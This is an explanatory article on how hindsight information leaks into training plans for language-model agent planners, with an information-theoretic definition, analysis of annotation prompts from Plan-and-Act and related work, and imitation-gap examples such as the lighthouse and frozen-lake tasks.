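# Information leakage from hindsight in training data for agent planners

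## What does it mean for a plan to leak the future?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking links, filling in forms or calling other software. Many agents divide this work between two models. A planner turns the task into a list of steps, and an executor turns each step into concrete actions. Developers commonly train the planner on example plans, which people or models often write after the task is over, with a full record of what happened. Information leakage from hindsight occurs when such a plan contains a fact that nobody could have known when the plan was needed.

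The problem can be seen in a small web task, where a user asks an agent to "follow the top contributor of this GitHub project". GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code, and following someone there means subscribing to news of their work. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this task to introduce its pairing of a planner with an executor. The planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify the top contributor and follow them. The executor turns the first step into a click on the "Contributors" link, and a page with names on it loads only after that click. The planner then writes a new plan, a step called replanning, and can include the contributor's name because it is now on the screen.

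A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt. At any decision, the history is everything in the trajectory up to that moment, including the user's request, and the future is everything after it. When the planner writes its opening plan, the history contains the request and the project's front page, while the list of contributors is still in the future.

Suppose that an annotator who can see the whole trajectory writes "follow Ana Ruiz" in the opening plan. The step is correct, because Ana Ruiz is the top contributor, but it is also a leak, because nothing on the front page points to her. The same step would be sound one click later. Erdogan and colleagues give a longer example of this timing, in which the user wants the number of successful orders in a shop for each month of 2022. The opening plan only directs the executor to generate a report and analyse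 it. The monthly counts enter the plan after the report has opened.

A correct plan can still be a bad example because of the way planners learn. They are usually trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which developers give a pretrained language model pairs of an input (here the request and the current page) and a target (the plan). Training adjusts the model's weights so that each token of the target (a word or a piece of one) becomes more probable given the input and the tokens before it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes this as imitating examples token by token. The procedure doesn't check whether the target follows from the input. If the input shows a bare front page and the plan includes the name Ana Ruiz, training makes the model more likely to produce the name, just as it makes the model more likely to open the contributors page.

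Annotators still have a good reason to write plans after the task is finished. Erdogan and colleagues point out that a model that has never had access to a website tends to produce plans that do not match how the site works, so they gave a model the finished trajectories and had it reconstruct plans from them. This kind of hindsight brings in both knowledge of the website and knowledge of what happened on one particular visit, and a useful definition of a leak has to distinguish the two.

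### A definition in bits

Privileged information is information that is available when developers make the training data or train the model, but not to the deployed model. The future of a trajectory is one example. An annotator can have privileged information without leaking it, because a leak occurs only when the information reaches the training target.

Let P be the plan, H the history, F the future and E the regularities of the environment, that is, the facts that hold from one attempt to the next. Leakage is the dependence of P on F that H and E do not account for. In the notation of information theory this is I(P;F|H,E), the conditional mutual information between the plan and the future given the history and the regularities. It answers a concrete question. Take a reader who already has the history and is thoroughly familiar with the environment: how much does the plan tell this reader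 about what is going to happen? With U for uncertainty (the technical term is entropy),

I(P;F|H,E) = U(F|H,E) − U(F|P,H,E).

The first term is the reader's uncertainty about the future before reading the plan, and the second is what remains after reading it.

Leakage is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a search will return eight results, each equally likely to be the right one. Finding it takes three such questions, so the reader starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. A plan that names the right result removes all of that uncertainty, so it leaks 3 bits. A plan that reveals only which half of the list contains it leaks 1 bit. If the annotator names the right result in half of the plans and writes "choose the best match" in the rest, the leak averages 1.5 bits per plan.

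A plan leaks the future if its details correlate across episodes with later events that the history does not reveal. A plan that names one of the eight results at random is poor and specific, but it leaks nothing because reading it doesn't help anyone predict the result.

The same quantity appears in recent theory about training language models, as the lowest divergence that training can reach. In on-policy self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a reference solution to each problem, and the student receives only the problem. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that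 the best possible student reproduces the average of the teacher's next-token probabilities across all the solutions the student cannot rule out. The remaining divergence equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's token and the hidden solution, given what the student has. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) derive the same term in *Self-Distilled RLVR* and stress that it does not depend on the student's weights.

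In the search example, an annotator with hindsight puts all the probability on the right result. A student can do no better than to give each of the eight results a probability of one eighth. The KL divergence between the two is exactly 3 bits, and this is the floor even for a larger model.

Both theorems are about single tokens and reference solutions. Applying them to plans means replacing the token with the plan and the solution with the future. The original formulas need no separate symbol for E, because the regularities already determine how probable each hidden solution is given the problem. In their comparison of training methods, Yang and colleagues mark the risk of leakage as not applicable to supervised fine-tuning. That is right when whoever wrote the targets had the same information as the student, which is not the case with hindsight annotation.

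*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the privileged information is the student's own future. The student writes a string of random bits, and a checker accepts the string only if all the bits are equal. With ten bits, the student succeeds once in 512 attempts. The teacher looks up the last bit of the student's finished string and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. At each position, the teacher's choice carries 1 bit of information that the student's history lacks. Given only that history, the choice looks like a fair coin flip, which is what the student already produces, so training changes nothing.

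The number of bits measures how strongly a plan depends on the future, not how much that dependence harms a planner trained on it. Suppose two equally good routes lead to the contributors page, and the recorded agent took each route half the time. A plan that matches the recorded route carries 1 bit about the future, but a planner that learns to pick a route at random will still reach the page every time. By contrast, a planner that learns to pick one of eight contributors at random will be wrong seven times in eight.

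Some training targets depend on the future by design. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) trains an agent to write down, before it starts, how the interaction is likely to unfold, and uses the completed trajectory to improve that expectation. In *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), the annotator may use later events to label a past action as critical or noisy, but must keep those events out of the reasoning that accompanies the label. A student that averages over many such labels learns something like a probability that an action will prove useful. That is reasonable for a forecast, but an executor treats a plan step such as "follow Ana Ruiz" as an instruction.

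### What hindsight can legitimately teach

A plan can mention something the planner has not yet seen without leaking the future. Erdogan and colleagues give a plan for creating a shipping report in the administration panel of an online shop. The planner starts from the panel's home page, and its plan directs the executor to the Reports section, then to the Shipping report, and then to a "Show Report" button on the report's own page, which the planner has not yet opened. The button is in the same place on every visit, so a planner trained on enough of these tasks can mention it without knowing how the current visit will go. The button's position is an environment regularity, whereas Ana Ruiz's place at the top of one project's list is an episode-specific fact, true of a single attempt.

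Planners badly need to learn regularities in how websites work. Erdogan and colleagues found that one of their planner's failed plans filtered a report on search terms by date, although that report has no date filter. Another plan sent the executor to an "Edit status" button that does not exist on GitLab, a code-hosting site similar to GitHub. Good examples from completed visits would correct both mistakes. A rule barring annotators from using anything they saw later in a trajectory would remove these corrections along with the leaks.

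The likely location of a kettle is a harder case, because kettles only tend to be in certain places. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) trained agents on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds and moves objects around a simulated house. A teacher model that had the exact location of every object corrected a student that did not. In one correction, the teacher directed the student to the right spot, giving the reason that kettles are likely to be on stove burners. A student can learn where kettles usually are, though not where the kettle is in a house it hasn't searched. The training had a similar effect with other objects, such as a watch, which an agent looked for on a side table and then a dresser, whereas an earlier version had searched the shelves one at a time.

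Suppose the kettle is on a stove burner in half of all houses and in each of four other places in an eighth of them. An agent that has learned these frequencies perfectly still has 2 bits of uncertainty about where the kettle is. If one annotator writes "try the stove burner first" for every house, the plans leak nothing. If another writes it only when the kettle is on the burner, and names the correct place otherwise, the plans leak 2 bits on average. Both annotators write the same sentence in half of the houses, so no one could tell them apart from one of those plans alone, only from plans across many episodes.

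This also means that a plan can leak the future even when the reason given for it sounds general. Choudhury and Sodhi instruct their teacher to justify each correction by common sense and not to mention the hidden locations, but the teacher still sees those locations when it chooses the corrected action. Had the kettle been in a cabinet, the teacher could have sent the student there with an equally sensible remark about cabinets. The student could learn to give such a reason, but the choice of place would still depend on hidden information.

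A target is realizable if a model could learn to produce it from the history alone. Choudhury and Sodhi measure how far a teacher falls short of this by the average distance between the action probabilities of the teacher, which has full information, and those of the best agent that has only the history. Robert and Qader say more simply that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time. In their example, one self-driving agent learned to drive with the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent, with only a camera, learned by copying the first. The copying worked because the layout can be recovered from the camera image. When the student cannot recover the information, copying produces an imitation gap, a loss of performance due to the teacher's extra knowledge.

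A planner cannot learn to predict the order number that a search will return. Erdogan and colleagues forbid their annotating model to describe search results that appear only later in the trajectory, and they give "find order number 178" as part of an acceptable step. That step is acceptable if the user wrote "cancel order 178", because the number is already in the history. If the user asked for the most recent pending order, the number comes from a later search result, and the plan should direct the executor to sort or search the orders instead.

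The request itself may have been written after the agent acted, which complicates this test. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) separates data pipelines that set the task before the agent acts from those that extract it from the trace afterwards. In the second kind, the order number can end up in the request. The plan is then clean by the definition above, but the request may be more specific than anything a real user would type.

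Leaks can also be harder to spot than a number or a name. *IdeaTrail* (2026), which concerns agents that develop research proposals, describes what happens when a model receives a finished proposal and has to invent the work that led to it. The early turns may look plausible but already contain the final method, its terminology or the rule behind the eventual choice. Web plans can leak in the same way. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' map tasks, a search for "Library at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University) returned nothing, and the planner switched to "Library near CMU". An annotator who had seen the failed search might begin the plan with the second wording, although nothing available before the search showed that the first would fail.

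It is debatable whether that choice of words would be a leak, because the answer depends on the range of situations in which the planner will work. If the map site always handles such searches this way, the better wording is a regularity that a planner can learn. Even in the GitHub example, the name Ana Ruiz is episode-specific for a planner that must handle any project on the site, but as stable as the position of a menu for one that only ever serves a single project whose top contributor has not changed in years. Any claim about whether a dataset leaks therefore assumes some range of deployment, and it is better to state that range.

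### Contamination, late documents and privacy

Three other problems are also called "leakage" or are closely related to it. Benchmark contamination is the appearance of test items in the training data. Robert and Qader give the example of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose problems ended up in the data from which models first learn language. Some models can complete half of the problem statements from memory, yet fail on tests published after their training ended. Contamination passes information from the test set to the training set, whereas a hindsight leak passes it from a later moment to an earlier one within a single training episode. A dataset can have either problem without the other, so removing every test item would not remove any hindsight leaks.

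Researchers who train models to forecast events face a closely related problem. They use past events with known outcomes, so a search tool may return documents published after the event that reveal the answer. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) calls this temporal leakage. Filtering documents by date would not catch a leaking plan, because the information about the future is in the text the model learns to write rather than in the documents it reads.

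Privacy leakage occurs when information reaches someone who is not entitled to it. The top contributor's name is public, so a plan that reveals it too early harms nobody's privacy. An agent that shows one customer's address to another commits a serious breach, even if it has no knowledge of the future. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for checking whether an agent's answers rest on evidence it was entitled to use, lists leakage from future context and leakage between users as separate faults. One of its sample questions asks whether an employee called Morgan, using only the material available to Morgan on 5 March, could have known that a client was likely to leave. The question rules out both later information and material that Morgan was not allowed to see.

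## How does hindsight get into a planner's training data?

Erdogan and colleagues published their annotation prompts in full, which makes it easiest to follow in their work how a finished task becomes a training plan. They built their data for WebArena-Lite, a benchmark in which agents do tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and the shop's administration panel. The benchmark has a training set and a separate test set of 165 tasks.

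### From finished runs to new plans

Erdogan and colleagues give a language model five requests from the training set at a time, and it writes ten similar ones. A filter removes requests that no agent could carry out, and an agent already trained on web tasks attempts the rest. A grading model labels each attempt a success or a failure, and only the successes stay in the data. This produced 923 new trajectories, which they added to 1,113 examples from the benchmark's own training set.

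These trajectories contain actions but no plans, so GPT-4o annotates them. It receives each finished trajectory with an instruction to "reverse-engineer" a plan from it, groups the recorded actions into a few high-level steps, and lists which actions belong to each. This ties every step to something that worked on the site, but it also means the plan summarizes actions that would not yet have happened at planning time.

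A successful trajectory gives the executor about eight training examples, one per action, but gives the planner only one. To make up for this, Erdogan and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 10,000 more pairs of requests and plans from samples of the existing ones. They then found the training examples most relevant to the planner's failures on held-out tasks and generated 5,000 variations on them. All this took less than an hour because no agent had to carry out the new plans.

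An invented plan has no trajectory behind it, so it has no later events to leak, but it can still pass on the effects of an earlier leak. For example, one of the original plans may include the step "follow Ana Ruiz", although the request mentions only the top contributor. A model asked to write a similar plan may then produce "follow Tom Becker" for another project. Tom Becker does not exist, but a planner trained on this pair still learns to write a name that nothing in the request or on the page supports.

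The prompt for the 5,000 variations does little to prevent this, because it includes no check that a name in the plan has a source in the request. GPT-4o has to vary the objects, names and places in the request, leave button and page names untouched, and change the plan as little as possible, which is a sensible way to preserve regularities in the environment. The prompt for choosing the examples to vary describes those examples as "perfect".

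### The annotation prompts

Erdogan and colleagues wrote two prompts for opening plans and two for replanning. In each pair, one prompt is for the annotator that makes the training data, and the other is for the model that later does the planning without hindsight. All four prompts include the request, along with the starting page for opening plans or the current page for replanning. They differ in what else they include.

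| Model | Further information it receives | What its reasoning should rest on | Ban on describing later search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator for opening plans | All recorded actions | The trajectory, possibly the starting page | No |
| Deployed planner | None | The request, possibly the starting page | No |
| Annotator for replanning | Past actions, earlier plans, future actions | Past and future actions | Yes |
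| Deployed replanner | Past actions, earlier plans | Past and future actions | No |

Both annotators see the later actions but not the later pages. The actions come with comments that describe the element involved or the state of the task. Typed text reveals which search terms the agent used, and the description of a click may name a product or a person. The last action is usually an exit message, which contains the answer if the user asked a question. In the task about monthly order counts, for example, it lists all twelve numbers.

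Only the prompt for the replanning annotator includes a rule against describing later search results. The rule comes with a warning that a model that has the true trajectory "might be tempted to output steps that directly describe" those results, and with substitute wording such as "analyze the search results".

The annotator for opening plans gets no such warning, although it needs the warning more because the agent hasn't seen any results when the task begins. Its prompt calls for steps with "every specific information needed for completing the task", because the executor may not have the whole task or trajectory. If the recorded agent ended up cancelling order 178, an annotator that takes this instruction literally has a reason to put the number in the plan. One of the prompt's example steps, "Find the order numbered ID12345", is meant to discourage any mention of scrolling, but it doesn't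 show whether the number came from the user or from a later page.

The prompts show only that the opening plans had less protection against leaks, not that the plans contain many leaks. In the examples that Erdogan and colleagues print, the trained planner leaves unknown results open, with steps such as "Analyze the report results". GPT-4o may well have avoided most leaks without a warning, but the paper includes no count of leaked facts in the training plans.

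Hindsight can also enter through the reasoning that accompanies each step. When Erdogan and colleagues adapted the opening-plan prompt for deployment, they changed it to base the reasoning on the user's request instead of the trajectory. They did not make this change to the replanner's prompt, which still refers to "the future actions they should take", a record that the annotator had but the deployed model does not. The phrase is harmless if the replanner takes it to mean the actions it is about to propose. Otherwise, the model has to reason from a record it lacks, after training on examples written with that record.

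Hindsight can enter the data through a later fact copied into a plan. It can also affect which branch a plan follows, the reasoning attached to an action, the wording of the request, the selection of runs, and the plans an executor receives as input.

### Facts in the plan

The same fact can be a leak in one training format and legitimate in another. *Agent LUMOS* (Yin, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to convert worked solutions from existing datasets into subgoals, actions and results. The solutions covered mathematics, multi-step questions, web tasks and questions about images, and yielded 55,382 training examples for planners. Some of these planners write one subgoal and wait for its result before writing the next, while others write all the subgoals in one pass.

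One question about a photograph is "The device in her hand is from which country?" The iterative planner first asks for the brand, receives the answer "Nintendo", and then writes the subgoal "Answer the country of Nintendo". A one-pass planner has to write "the country of the device brand" because it has no results yet. GPT-4 has the solution in both cases. If GPT-4 wrote "Nintendo" in the second subgoal, the example would be sound for the iterative planner but would leak information to the one-pass planner.

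Yin and colleagues describe a failure that looks like the result of such training. The question was which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The iterative planner identified the actress as Shirley Temple, then generated a subgoal about her. The one-pass planner's first subgoal was also to identify the woman, but its next was to find the government position held by Madonna. That subgoal should have referred to the answer to the first instead of giving a name. This is a single case, though, and language models also invent names for other reasons.

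The broader scores also have more than one possible explanation. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the iterative planner scored 45.9% and the one-pass planner 39.2%, with both using the same question-answering tool. On a set of school mathematics problems, the one-pass planner scored higher, at 50.5% to 47.1%. Yin and colleagues point out that the next subgoal in mathematics is often the same whatever number the last one produced. The one-pass planner does worse where later steps depend on earlier answers, which is where leaked facts would do the most harm. But it would also do worse there if its training data contained no leaked facts, because it has less information when it plans.

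Some specific details do no harm. Erdogan and colleagues tell their replanning annotator to write "Type 'I love this product' as a review" instead of "Type an appropriate review". The annotator can take those words from a later action, so in a narrow sense they carry information about the future. But if the user wants a favourable review and has not dictated one, a planner that invents its own wording will do just as well.

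### The choice of branch

A plan can also leak the future even when all its words come from the request. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' tests, a user wanted the names of customers who were unhappy with the "Chloe tank". The planner told the executor to search for "Chloe tank", which missed the "Chloe Plastic Tank". A search for "chloe" would have found it, and a plan written in hindsight could specify that search using only a word from the request.

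Suppose an annotator saw the shorter search succeed and then wrote "search for 'chloe'" in the opening plan. The choice of words would reflect hindsight, as with "Library near CMU". A ban on describing search results would not exclude this plan, because it describes none.

As a remedy, Erdogan and colleagues propose more training examples in which the agent falls back on a broader term after a narrow one fails. Their prompt for opening plans permits conditional steps, but it also requires the annotator to keep the recorded order of actions and assign the actions to steps, with a warning that deviations "will be PENALIZED". An annotator following these rules will tend to describe the branch the agent took and leave out the alternatives.

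It can be hard to tell whether a later action reveals new information or only an existing intention. *DeliveryBench* (Mao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulates a city in which agents work as food couriers and try to earn a profit. Three people also played, and the best human run on each of nine maps provided a total of 2,110 pairs of observations and actions. GPT-4o then added reasoning, reflection and a plan to each pair. It was given the player's next five actions to write the plan.

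A player who has just collected a meal almost certainly intends to deliver it, so a plan to do that reveals nothing new. But a player working as a courier doesn't know which orders are available until they open the list. If a model that can see the next five actions writes a plan just before that moment, the plan could already include the order the player is going to accept. The actions alone don't show which ones the player had planned and which were reactions to new information.

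The annotations were still useful. An open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) lost $7.20 an hour in the game before training and $7.80 an hour after training on the human actions alone. After training on the annotated actions, it earned $3.20 an hour. Because the annotations added reasoning and reflection as well as plans, these figures do not isolate the effect of the plans.

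The test may also have understated the harm from leaks. Mao and colleagues ran it on one of the nine maps that people had played, with fixed random seeds so that every run generated the same orders. An order that leaked into a training plan could therefore have appeared again in the test, whereas a courier working on other days would face different orders.

### Reasoning written after the action is known

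Many agents write out their reasoning before each action. Recordings of people, however, usually contain only the actions, so a model has to write the reasoning afterward, when it can already see the action. The technique goes back to *STaR* (2022), in which Zelikman and colleagues trained a language model on its own written reasoning. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, so the reasoning appeared to have been written without it.

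This works well for a mathematics problem because the problem determines the answer, so good reasoning could have reached it without the hint. But in a web task, the correct click may depend on a page the agent has not opened, in which case no sound reasoning leads to it.

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the technique to an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. A model treats the recorded path as known future information and writes reasoning to explain each action. In deployment, the agent instead writes its reasoning first and then chooses an action that follows from it.

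A recorded agent might face eight files with similar names, open the third and find the right figures. If nothing on the screen favors the third file, a model that has to explain the choice must make up a reason, and the student learns to produce equally confident reasons for arbitrary choices. Xue and colleagues require the reasoning to include an accurate summary of what is on the screen. This should prevent the model from describing things that are not there, but an accurate description of the eight file names still doesn't give it a reason to pick the third.

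The first stage of their training, which uses about 1,000 trajectories with hindsight reasoning, raised the agent's success rate on desktop tasks by 2.62 percentage points. It also taught the agent habits such as checking its work before finishing, so the gain may not come from hindsight reasoning alone. Erdogan and colleagues use the same method for their executor, showing a teacher model the correct action and having it write the reasoning. For their planner, the teacher writes its reasoning before the plan. Adding reasoning to both models raised their final score from 53.94% to 57.58%, but this result doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of reasoning.

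### Requests written after the trajectory

Hindsight can also enter through the task itself. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* compares six pipelines for making web-agent data. In NNetNav, one model explores a website freely, and another then writes a request that the exploration would have satisfied. Explorer refines the request during exploration. InSTA and Go-Browse set the request before an agent attempts it, and AgentTrek takes it from a tutorial. Erdogan and colleagues also start with the request and add only the plan afterwards.

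Suppose a freely exploring agent opens one of eight products for no particular reason, and the labelling model labels this with the instruction "show me the reviews of the blue raincoat". The click now looks like the obvious response to a clear instruction. The plan can name the raincoat without leaking anything, but the planner gets no practice with a request like "find me something for the rain", which would require it to plan a comparison of several products.

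Writing the request first reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Structured Distillation* introduces a pipeline in which a model explores the site before writing any requests, so that the requests refer to users, products and repositories that exist. A separate agent then attempts each request on a freshly reset site, without the notes from the exploration. What the first model learned can reach the trajectory only through the wording of the request. Real users sometimes ask for things that a site does not have, probably more often than the requests in such a dataset do.

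### Keeping only successful runs

Discarding failed runs can introduce hindsight into a dataset even without an annotator. Suppose 800 agents each choose at random from eight search results, one of which is correct, with no second try. About 100 choose correctly. Across all 800 runs, an agent's choice provides no information about which result is correct, but among the 100 successes it is always the correct one and so provides 3 bits.

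A planner trained on those 100 runs can learn that the first choice always works, but still not which result to choose. Plans based on these runs will go straight from opening a result to acting on it, with no step for checking the result or going back. The runs that would have shown the need for such a step are among the 700 that the filter removed.

Filtering is usually worthwhile despite this drawback, because failed runs contain many actions that a model shouldn't copy. *Structured Distillation* kept 2,322 of 3,000 trajectories and found that the filter improved the resulting agent. The risk is greatest in tasks where success depends partly on luck, which may be more common than they seem. Xue and colleagues note that identical actions can have different results on a real computer because of network delays and small differences in how the screen is drawn.

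Developers also edit the runs they keep. Xue and colleagues use a judge model to find redundant steps in successful trajectories and mask them. For impossible tasks, where the correct outcome is for the agent to report that the task cannot be done, they remove all the intermediate actions and keep only the reasoning and the final report.

When a user asks for a setting that a program does not have, the agent may need to open several menus before it can be sure the setting is missing. An edited example that goes straight from the first screen to the report of failure trains the agent to give up before looking. If the editing instead keeps the intermediate steps in the agent's input and removes them only as training targets, the conclusion still follows from the history. The description in *EvoCUA* fits either kind of editing.

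### Leaked plans as input to the executor

A leaked fact in a plan can affect the executor as well as the planner. In Erdogan and colleagues' system, the executor learns to predict the recorded action from the whole plan, the current page and its own past actions.

Suppose the plan includes the step "follow Ana Ruiz", and the executor is on the contributors page. The executor's target, following Ana Ruiz, is not a leak, because her name is now on the screen. But the executor can get this example right either by reading the list or by copying the name from the plan. If the plans in its training data always contain the right name, copying is easier and never fails.

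In deployment, the planner has no hindsight and may guess the name. An executor that has learned to read the list might recover from a wrong guess, but one that has learned to copy the name from the plan will look for the wrong person. Training the executor on the deployed planner's plans would expose it to such errors, whereas plans reconstructed from the correct actions would not contain them.

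A single model that both plans and acts can have the same problem. In Mao and colleagues' game, the agent's normal input includes its plan from the previous step. If the training examples follow this format, the input at each step contains a plan that GPT-4o wrote with access to the action the model must predict. The model could do well in training by inferring the action from that plan. In the game, its performance would depend on its own earlier plan being equally good.

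### What the test results can and cannot show

Erdogan and colleagues tested each version of their planner with three executors, without replanning. The table gives the percentage of the 165 test tasks that each combination completed.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Executor trained on benchmark data | Executor trained on benchmark and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 36.36 | 36.97 |
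| Untrained | 14.21 | 17.16 | 23.63 |
| Trained on 1,113 plans | 22.42 | 16.36 | 20.60 |
| With plans from synthetic trajectories added | 24.24 | 27.28 | 30.30 |
| With 10,000 invented plans added | 27.10 | 38.18 | 39.40 |
| With 5,000 targeted plans added | 29.63 | 42.42 | 43.63 |

With the strongest executor, in the last column, the system completed 61 tasks without a planner, 39 with an untrained planner, and 34 with a planner trained on 1,113 plans. After both expansions, it completed 72. The difference between 39 and 34 could easily be chance, but the drop from 61 is too large for that, so this executor still did better without a planner after the first round of training.

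Erdogan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the planner learned the particulars of its training examples and did not generalize to new tasks. Leakage may also have contributed. It would produce similar symptoms, because a planner can reproduce an unpredictable name from its training data only by memorizing which request the name belongs to. Both problems would lead to specific but wrong plans on new tasks.

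The results with the untrained executor complicate both explanations. With that executor, training the planner on the same 1,113 plans raised the success rate from 14.21% to 22.42%, so the planner must have learned something useful from them. Perhaps the trained executors had learned to follow plans too closely, as they might after training on plans that were always right. Or a mediocre plan may only have hindered them, because they already handled the websites well.

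The planner's improvement after the expansions gives some reason to doubt that leaks were common. Only about 2,000 of the final 17,000 plans came directly from trajectories, so the expansions would have diluted any leaks. But GPT-4o modelled the invented plans on the originals. If the originals had been full of unsupported names, many of the invented plans would probably have had them too, and the planner would have had little chance to improve as much as it did. A smaller number of leaks would be compatible with all the scores.

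None of the reported runs varies only leakage. Replanning raised the best score in the table to 53.94%, but a replanner can also read each new page, so the effect of leakage can't be determined from that gain. A direct test would have GPT-4o annotate the same 1,113 trajectories twice, once with the existing prompt for opening plans and once with the warning from the replanning prompt added. If planners trained on the two sets performed equally well with the same executor, the kind of leakage the warning prevents could not explain much of the early failure.

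## What does a model learn from plans it could not have written itself?

Suppose a key is in the left drawer of a desk in 70% of homes and in the right drawer in the other 30%. A teacher that knows where the key is always opens the correct drawer. A student learns by copying the teacher but sees only two closed drawers, so every home looks the same to it. The student therefore learns to choose at random, opening the left drawer 70% of the time and the right drawer 30% of the time.

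A student that samples from these probabilities finds the key on the first try in 58% of homes (0.7² + 0.3²). Always opening the left drawer first would succeed in 70%. If the student could look into both drawers beforehand without penalty, it would succeed every time. The teacher is given the key's location and never looks, so the training data contain no examples of looking.

A planner that learns from leaked plans is in the same position as this student.

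### Why the student learns the average

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the teacher's choice. Let h be the history, c the hidden fact, q(a|h,c) the teacher's probability of choosing action a, and p(a|h) the student's. Averaged over the hidden facts that are compatible with the history, the loss is

L(p) = −Σ_c P(c|h) Σ_a q(a|h,c) log p(a|h).

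The student's probability does not depend on c, so the sum over c can come first:

L(p) = −Σ_a q̄(a|h) log p(a|h), where q̄(a|h) = Σ_c P(c|h) q(a|h,c).

Here q̄ is the average of the teacher's choices over everything the student cannot see. The loss equals the entropy of q̄ plus the KL divergence from q̄ to p. The student controls only the divergence, which is zero when p equals q̄ and positive otherwise, so the best student under log loss predicts q̄. Hossain et al. and Yang et al. restate this result for the tokens of a language model.

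Log loss can even be higher for a student that does better at the task. The student that has learned 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 bits. One that opens the left drawer 99% of the time finds the key more often, in almost 70% of homes, but its average loss is 2.0 bits because it loses 6.6 bits whenever the teacher opens the right drawer. Further training would pull it back towards 0.7, because the loss measures how well the student predicts the teacher's choice, not how often it finds the key.

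Developers can recover part of the difference by having the model always output its most probable action. In the drawer example, this raises success from 58% to 70%. It doesn't help when the choices are equally likely, as with the eight search results. It also cannot produce the missing look, because an action that the teacher never takes has an average probability of zero.

For a planner, the action can be a whole plan. The student averages the probabilities of plans, not their contents, so if it has seen only definite plans, it learns to write one definite plan or another and doesn't learn to write "check both drawers". It learns the teacher's confident wording without the knowledge behind it.

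### The lighthouse and the frozen lake

Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) met this problem early because their simulators can often give the teacher a complete map. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2021) proved the averaging result for students of such teachers and coined the term "imitation gap". They used it for the mismatch between the teacher's choices and the student's, but later work often measures the gap by the reward the student loses.

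Their simplest example, 1D-Lighthouse, puts an agent in the middle of a line with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but the student can see only a few squares in each direction. A sensible student would pick a direction, walk until the end came into view, and turn around if the goal was not there. But the teacher goes left from the middle in half of the training cases and right in the other half, so the student learns to choose a direction at random at every step until an end comes into view.

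The number of extra steps grows quickly with distance. Suppose each end is ten steps away and the student can see one square ahead. The teacher needs 10 steps and the sensible student averages 19. The coin-flipping student averages about 91, including 81 just to bring an end into view.

In another of their examples, Poisoned Doors, a student that imitates the teacher does worse on average than it would by making a safe choice that the teacher never makes. One of four doors has a combination lock and is always worth 1 point. The other three are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random, is worth 2 points, and opening either of the others loses 2. The teacher knows which door is worth 2 points and opens it. The student learns to choose among the three unlocked doors at random, for an average loss of two-thirds of a point. A student that had worked out the combination could earn 1 point every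 time, but the teacher never demonstrates opening the locked door.

The paper's *Appendix* describes a variant similar to the drawer example, in which the step of looking is missing. The agent has to cross a maze in the dark and can press a switch to turn on the light. The teacher follows the shortest path whether the light is on or off, so it never presses the switch, and its demonstrations show perfect moves made while the screen is black.

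*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington et al., 2021) derives a closely related theorem and measures how much such copying can lower the student's score. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation.) In the paper's frozen-lake task, an agent must cross a lake that has a patch of weak ice. Each step loses 2 points, reaching the goal earns 20, and falling through the ice loses 100. The teacher knows where the weak patch is and crosses directly, avoiding it. The student's picture of the lake doesn't show the patch, so it should walk around the lake, which would earn 4 points, but it copies the teacher's direct crossing and averages −26.6.

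Their second task, Tiger Door, includes a button that reveals where the hazard is. Pressing it takes a short detour and allows a score of 2. The student never presses it but instead walks to one of the two possible goals. It averages −54, the same as random guessing would, because a correct guess earns 6 and a wrong one after the same number of steps earns −114.

In both tasks the teacher plays perfectly given what it knows. Warrington and colleagues attribute the failure to the teacher not knowing which information the student lacks. They also prove that if the student can reproduce the teacher's choices exactly from its own observations, copying leads to the best policy available to the student. This is not guaranteed if the student only comes close, because even a small remaining divergence can come with an arbitrarily low reward, for example when a rare mistake does great damage.

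Hindsight plans for web tasks have an advantage over these examples because the recorded agent in Erdogan and colleagues' data had no privileged information when it acted. It had to open the contributors page or the list of orders to find what it needed, and an annotator who summarizes its actions will usually keep that step. The plan may read "go to the Contributors section, then follow Ana Ruiz". This plan keeps the lookup, but its second step no longer depends on what the agent finds there. The lookup disappears only if an annotator or an editing program removes it as redundant, which is easy to do when the answer is already known.

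### When a guess becomes evidence

The lighthouse student flips a coin at every step because its training covers positions that an agent reaches by wandering. A student with a memory, trained instead on the teacher's own walks, would flip a coin once and keep going in that direction, because in those walks a step to the right is always followed by another step to the right. It would reach an end much sooner, but it would be treating its own coin flip as information about where the goal is, and its training would include no examples of what to do at an empty end.

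*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every opened box in the records contains a prize. A model trained on these records reasonably gives each box a probability of one half. But once it has picked a box, it predicts a prize with certainty.

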